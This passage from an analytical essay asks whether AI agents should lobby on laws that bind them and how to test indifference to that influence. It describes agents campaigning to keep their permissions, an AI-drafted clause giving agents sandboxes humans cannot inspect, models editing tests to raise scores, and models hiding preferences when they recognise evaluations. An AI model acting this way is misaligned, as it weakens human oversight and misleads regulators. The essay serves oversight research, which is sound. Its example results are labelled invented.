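The result is different if the company pays the 2 only when the council repeals the rule. An agent trained on the lottery sees no connection between its work and the bonus, so it does nothing. An agent held to the counterfactual law still has a motive to campaign, because that design neutralises only the effect of repeal on the agent's own permissions. But if the campaign raises the probability of repeal by 0.5, a bonus of 2 adds only 1 to the agent's expected reward, so the bonus would have to be slightly larger for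 the agent to campaign. Paying for the work is safer than paying for the result, because an agent that has earned its reward when the lawyer approves the text has no reason to look for other ways to sway the council.

Changing the law is the agent's *task* when a person asks for that particular change, such as by telling the agent to submit an objection by Friday. It is a *means* when the agent chooses it to achieve something else, as when an agent told to shorten delivery times starts writing to councillors. Indifference is meant to prevent this second kind of conduct. An instruction to raise profits "by any lawful method" lies in between. It is safer to read it as permitting lobbying but not asking for it, which leaves an indifferent agent with no reason to start.

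Nay's 2023 experiment is an early example of giving a model lobbying as a task. The model had to judge whether each bill was relevant to a company, explain its reasoning, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It worked from the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the business description in the company's annual report. It stated a confidence above 90 in 433 of 485 cases and was right in 79% of those, only slightly more than its overall accuracy of 75.1%.

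The letters are more informative than the scores. Nay asked the model for a more self-serving letter about drug prices and told it to give broader reasons rather than admit the motive. The letter praised the bill's goals and asked that price negotiators consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing, in the name of fair prices. The model had no stake in drug prices, and its instructions supplied both the motive and the concealment, so making it indifferent to the law would not have changed the letter.

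Since then, *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* has made such concealment a research subject, and more has become known about the emails against the South Coast clean-air rules in California. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a political consultant with ties to the gas industry organised the comments through CiviClick, an AI-powered service. Few of the supposed senders answered the agency's inquiry, and most of those who did denied having sent anything. In both the California campaign and Nay's experiment, people decided what the software should argue for.

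Software may soon read the letters as well. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses reports that the US Department of Transportation wants Google's Gemini model to do 80% to 90% of the work of writing its regulations, with staff largely monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". An agent that lobbied such a department would be trying to persuade another model, possibly one very similar to itself.

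A loyal agent has even more options in a lawsuit. It might out-argue the other side's lawyers, delay the case until the other side runs out of money, move assets out of its reach, press the legislature to change the law, forge evidence or bribe the judge. A duty to follow the law rules out the forgery, the bribe and some of the asset transfers. Indifference removes the agent's own motive to press for a new law. Better arguments and some of the delay remain possible under both, and they may decide the case. If a landowner has a claim worth 5 and fighting the company's agent costs 6, the landowner will drop the claim, however strong it is.

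*Law-Following AI 3* proposes a clause for disputes between the two AI developers, under which neither may use AI to its advantage in a legal proceeding unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology. The landowner would benefit from such a clause, but would have to get the company to agree to it before the dispute began.

### Should an agent work on a law that binds it?

There are good reasons to let agents take part in debates about the law. The drone may know better than anyone that the low-flight rule delays medicines, or that its own flights are dangerous in fog. Public comments can lead an agency to adjust a rule to circumstances it had overlooked. Nay thinks cheaper lobbying might help charities and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations, though he suspects campaign donations have more influence than any letter.

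The fleet's obedience is another argument for letting it give evidence about the low-flight rule. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve, and Kolt fears that under perfect enforcement, people who challenge a bad law would be punished before they could make their case. If the fleet never breaks the rule, it will never cause a trial that shows the rule is foolish. If the designers also forbid it to give evidence, they remove one of the few remaining ways for its experience to reach lawmakers.

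The case against having AI agents draft laws about AI is that they have a conflict of interest. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines clauses that agents wrote for such laws. One would give every AI an encrypted sandbox that it "controls exclusively", and only the AI would hold the cryptographic keys, so a human inspector could not look inside. Another would give agents a grace period for learning and adaptation. Other clauses would restrain agents, including a ban on using coercive code against one another. The sandbox clause shows that a fluent draft can include a provision that would greatly weaken human control, and a tired legislative assistant might leave it in. It is not evidence that the agents planned to escape supervision, because they were doing a drafting exercise.

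*Recusal*, under which the agent takes no part in work on a law that binds it, would keep that clause out of the draft. It is too broad as a general rule, because contract, privacy and copyright law bind almost any useful agent. It may also achieve little if the company replaces the agent with another that runs on the same base model. Recusal makes most sense for a narrow set of laws on inspecting, correcting and switching off AI agents, where losing an agent's advice matters less than the danger of letting it weaken its own supervision. Lawmakers could still ask it factual questions and check the answers.

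*Disclosure* suits ordinary rules such as the one on low flight. Each submission would state that an agent wrote it, who asked for it, and whether the rule binds the agent. The council could then count submissions by principal, so the fleet's 100 comments would count as one, short of the 60 that the council requires. Nay asks how legislators should amend lobbying disclosure laws to cover AI, and how they should distinguish a helpful tool from an AI that influences policy itself. National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* reports that in October 2026 a federal advisory body began studying how agencies handle public comments. The body's notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but doesn't specifically mention AI. However, disclosure depends on honest labels, and a campaign that puts real people's names on comments they never wrote won't provide them.

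*Human approval* makes a named person responsible for each submission or lawsuit. It doesn't make the decision neutral, since that person works for a company that gains from repeal. Someone who approves a hundred comments in a morning is also only another token human. Approval is more useful for a test case, where there is one decision and time to consider it. The person can ask whether the company wants the ruling for its own sake or the agent has only found a way to shorten its routes.

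Lawmakers could also make improper influence less rewarding. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might set aside regulatory directives issued by AI henchmen or substantially traceable to them. Suppose a court could likewise cancel the non-enforcement letter if the drone had obtained it without disclosure. The request brings the drone an expected 0.5 × 6 = 3 for a cost of 1, so it stops being worthwhile once the probability of cancellation exceeds two thirds, which requires a high rate of detection. Cancelling a statute on these grounds would also be much harder to justify, because elected representatives voted for it and other people have arranged their affairs around it.

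## What has been tested, and how could indifference to the law be tested?

Most of the evidence for the four designs consists of theorems about idealised agents. Researchers have also run small simulations of some of them, and others have tested language models on related abilities, such as obeying the law or drafting it. Nobody appears to have trained a language model to be indifferent to its own influence on the law and then checked whether it tries to change the law.

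### Simulations of indifferent agents

Holtman's car factory comes closest to legislation, because a footnote compares the button to a new law. The simulated agent doesn't learn. It predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator, so its forecasts are always right. A single number, how much one act of lobbying shifts the time of the button press, represents the agent's skill, the gaps in any rules against lobbying and the public's ability to resist. In a follow-up paper, Holtman tried eight values of this number, and the correcting term again stopped all the lobbying. These simulations check the algebra well, but they are no evidence of how a real council would react.

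Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two settings. In the first, the walk to the ice cream, a person blocks the short path. The researchers scored each agent twice, by the reward its designers had specified and by a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for pushing the person into the river.

| Agent | Conduct | Specified reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
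| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acting at random 10% of the time | Takes the short path only after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The second setting is better evidence about trained systems because the agents were small neural networks that learned from experience. They recommended ten types of article to ten types of user over 2,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Users came back more often after good recommendations and grew fonder of whatever topics they saw. The researchers wanted the agents to have an incentive to earn users' loyalty but not to change users' tastes.

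Path-specific training slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. An older method, which moved the systems to different users at every step, looked even better at first because it slowed learning. Later its recommendations became more accurate and tastes drifted further. A designer who tested a drone too early in its training could likewise mistake slow learning for indifference.

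Neither experiment concerns law. The other experiments on these designs don't either; they involve rocks and diamonds, career advice and betting games. Hudson used language models, but to study shutdown.

### Do language models obey the law?

How much today's agents would gain from changing the law depends partly on whether they obey it.

The Aithos Foundation, a Dutch research nonprofit, has tested eighteen leading models in simulated businesses where they can send emails, edit customer records and make phone calls. Each of its ten scenarios concerns one provision of the EU's AI Act or its data protection regulation, the GDPR. The instructions would often be acceptable elsewhere, but following them in the scenario breaks the law. In one scenario, a telecom company tells its agent to collect lifestyle data for advertisers during a routine upgrade. In another, an executive wants an assistant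 to book a dental appointment without revealing that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges reads the transcript and decides whether the agent broke the law. The models complied with the law in 14% to 56% of runs.

In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the foundation told the models to obey EU law and gave them the relevant provisions and examples of breaches, including the test scenarios themselves. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. According to Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law*, no model in the first round ever refused to pressure a confused elderly customer into an upgrade or to infer employees' emotions from their emails.

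Readers of the follow-up objected that the operator orders the illegal act while also telling the model to obey the law. One reply pointed out that a company's legal and marketing departments could easily give an agent such conflicting instructions. Even so, the test only measures how a model resolves a conflict between its orders and the law, so a low score doesn't show that the model would break the law on its own initiative.

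*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim et al., 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by using harmless requests that an agent can carry out either lawfully or unlawfully. A program then checks the agent's actions against a list of violations. Runs count only if the model uses the necessary tool, and in those runs seven models from 2025 acted lawfully 38% to 55% of the time. Adding the text of the law to the instructions of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no difference. The test covers only an agent's first response, and in the category with the fewest valid runs, only about 30% counted.

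*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) translates regulations into rules that a program can check, then subjects agents to urgency, appeals to authority and similar pressures. Under these pressures, agents that still succeeded at their tasks often complied with the rules much less.

Many current agents therefore resemble the AI henchman more than the drone that always obeys the law. A model that will break a rule when told to has less to gain from the rule's repeal, so the incentive to lobby may be hard to see while agents still break rules. If developers make their agents more law-abiding without making them indifferent to their influence on the law, that incentive will grow.

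### Writing the rules and altering the score

*Can AI agents make law?* provides the most detailed evidence on drafting. In each of 40 sessions, one language model played six or seven characters who debated and wrote a constitution for a community of AI agents. The sessions used models from six families and produced 627 clauses.

The models' drafts were competent but often incomplete. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence, only 18 named who could do it. Of 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 granted a right to do so, four restricted it and none banned it. Clauses about humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 sessions.

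There are simpler explanations for these figures than self-interest. The prompt described a virtual world that belonged to AIs and that humans only visited, and it didn't ask for clauses about humans. The researchers think the models treated self-modification as a kind of learning, which people generally regard as a right. Testing whether the models favoured themselves would require asking them to write the same constitution for somebody else, which the study didn't do.

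There is more direct evidence that models interfere with the standards people use to judge them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found models that raised their scores by editing tests or exploiting flaws in grading programs. This is closer to tampering with the drone's legal database than to lobbying, because a model can edit a test in seconds and see the result at once, whereas a campaign for repeal may take years and depends on persuading people. The findings make a motive to change the law more plausible, but they don't show that any model has one.

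### Why the proofs do not cover a language model

The proofs about the four designs assume an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by what is true under every optimal policy. Developers build language models differently. They first train a model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score determines the adjustments, but the trained model need not pursue it. The model acquires habits that worked well in training, and many different habits may have worked equally well.

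Suppose a developer trains a language model on the lottery, where a campaign always costs 1 and never affects the law, and the model stops campaigning. It may have learned to give no weight to its influence on the law, but it could just as well have learned not to spend money on letters, since both habits earn the same score in training. If a local newspaper later offers to print the drone's letters for free, a model that only learned to save money may start writing them.

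Even a model that had learned exactly the intended objective would sometimes face a tie. If writing a letter about the law uses no resources the model needs, the letter neither raises nor lowers its score, so the objective doesn't determine whether the model writes it. That then depends on habits from earlier training, and the text it learned from contains many complaints about regulation.

The gap can also help the designer. Even if training rewarded lobbying, a model might never discover this, particularly if the benefits arrived years later.

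Holtman's proof for his corrected agent holds for every world that his mathematical model can describe, but the first part of his paper leaves open what happens if the agent has to learn. The second part applies the correction to an agent in which a machine-learning system supplies the predictions and a separate planning program maximises the corrected reward. If a language model supplied the predictions, the proof would apply to the planner as long as the proof's other assumptions held, but in most current agents the language model chooses the actions itself.

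Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a similar objection to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. She accepts that the law may be a more legitimate standard than a developer's values, but sees no reason to think that training an agent to follow it would be technically easier. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears law-abiding during evaluation but behaves differently once supervision weakens. She cites evidence from others, including Anthropic experiments in which models deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit prohibitions.

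Kevin Schawinski, head of the Swiss company Modulos, went further, telling Raconteur that a language model is neither lawful nor unlawful and simply takes the easiest path to whatever goal it has. That seems too strong, because models in the Aithos tests had the same goals but differed widely in how often they obeyed the law. Training affects lawfulness, even if nobody can yet work out the effect from the training objective. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training can also produce indifference.

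### One rule, two halves of a town

The constitution study suggests how to design such an experiment, by varying whom a rule binds and keeping everything else the same. The design and results below are invented.

A company runs two delivery agents, one in the eastern half of a town and one in the western half. The tested agent works in the east, and its score counts only its own deliveries. While planning routes, it finds a council notice inviting comments on a draft ban on low flight. The ban would apply in the east in one version of the test and in the west in the other. The company's losses and the residents' benefits are the same in both versions. The agent can submit a comment, but nobody has asked it to, and writing one takes a little time away from its deliveries. The tester counts how often the agent objects to the ban.

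If the agent objects out of loyalty to the company, or because it thinks the ban is bad policy, it should object equally often in both versions. If it wants to keep its own permissions, it should object more often when the ban would apply in the east.

Suppose the agent objects in 80 of 200 runs when the ban would bind it and in 50 of 200 when the ban would bind the other agent. The calculation is:

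- gap: 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points
- standard error: √(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points
- 95% interval: 15 ± 1.96 × 4.6, or about 6 to 24 points

If the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The interval is correct only if all 400 runs are independent, and they may not be. If the tester wrote only 20 scenarios and ran each version ten times per scenario, runs of the same scenario would tend to have similar results. For GPT-4.1, Lichkovski and colleagues got an interval of 45.7% to 53.2% with the usual method, but allowing for similarities between related requests widened it to between 40.2% and 58.8%, about two and a half times as wide. If the drone's interval widened as much, it would run from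 about −7 to 37 points and would include zero. Comparing the two versions scenario by scenario would help, because it removes differences between scenarios that affect both versions equally, but the best remedy is to write many more scenarios.

A gap of zero would not prove complete indifference. An agent that objected in 40% of runs of both versions would show no special concern for its own permissions, but it might be lobbying for the company. The tester could check this by adding a third version in which the ban applies to a town where the company does no business.

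The same test could show whether a design works. A developer would run it before and after training the agent on the lottery, and look for a gap that shrinks towards zero while the agent remains equally obedient. Showing that a gap is small takes more runs than detecting a large one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 660 independent runs of each version.

### What would spoil the test

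A model that recognises the test may hide its preference. Suppose it recognises the test in half of the runs where the ban would bind it, and in those runs objects only as often as it does when the ban would bind the other agent. It would object in about 65 of 200 runs instead of 80. The measured gap would be 7.5 percentage points, with an interval of about −1 to 16, and the tester could easily conclude that the model was indifferent.

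Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. The tester can make recognition less likely by placing the notice in the middle of a long, ordinary working day. Excluding runs where the model mentions a test would help only a little, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Because a model that recognises the test may narrow the gap in order to pass, a large gap is stronger evidence of a motive than a small gap is of indifference.

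An agent that would ignore the ban could also show a small gap, because it has little reason to oppose the ban. After each run, the tester should impose the ban and observe whether the agent detours. If it keeps flying low, it is disobeying the ban, and the tester can't use its result to judge whether an obedient agent would be indifferent.

A large gap could arise just because the agent knows more about its own district. For example, it might object to the eastern ban because it has seen how many medicines the detours would delay. The tester should give it the same information about both districts and add versions in which the council proposes to relax an existing ban. An agent that wants more freedom would support relaxing the eastern ban more often than the western one, while an agent that merely has more to say about the east would also raise more objections to relaxing the ban there.

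Small details of the set-up can also affect the results. In *Can AI agents make law?*, one character spoke first in every session because its file came first alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses traceable to a character, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. In two of the six model families, a character who was supposed to oppose the rest voted for every clause. The tester should therefore vary which half of the town the notice mentions first, randomly assign the agent to the east or the west, and check that it understands which deliveries are its own. Whoever decides whether a comment counts as an objection should not know which version produced it.

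The test would also cover only written comments, so the tester would need further versions for the agent's other ways of influencing the council.

Finally, a developer who trained an agent on the test until the gap disappeared might only have taught it to ignore council notices. Lichkovski and colleagues guard against a similar problem by publishing a sample of their requests and keeping the rest private. A tester could do the same with the towns and replace the council notice in the private set with a court case or a letter from the aviation office.
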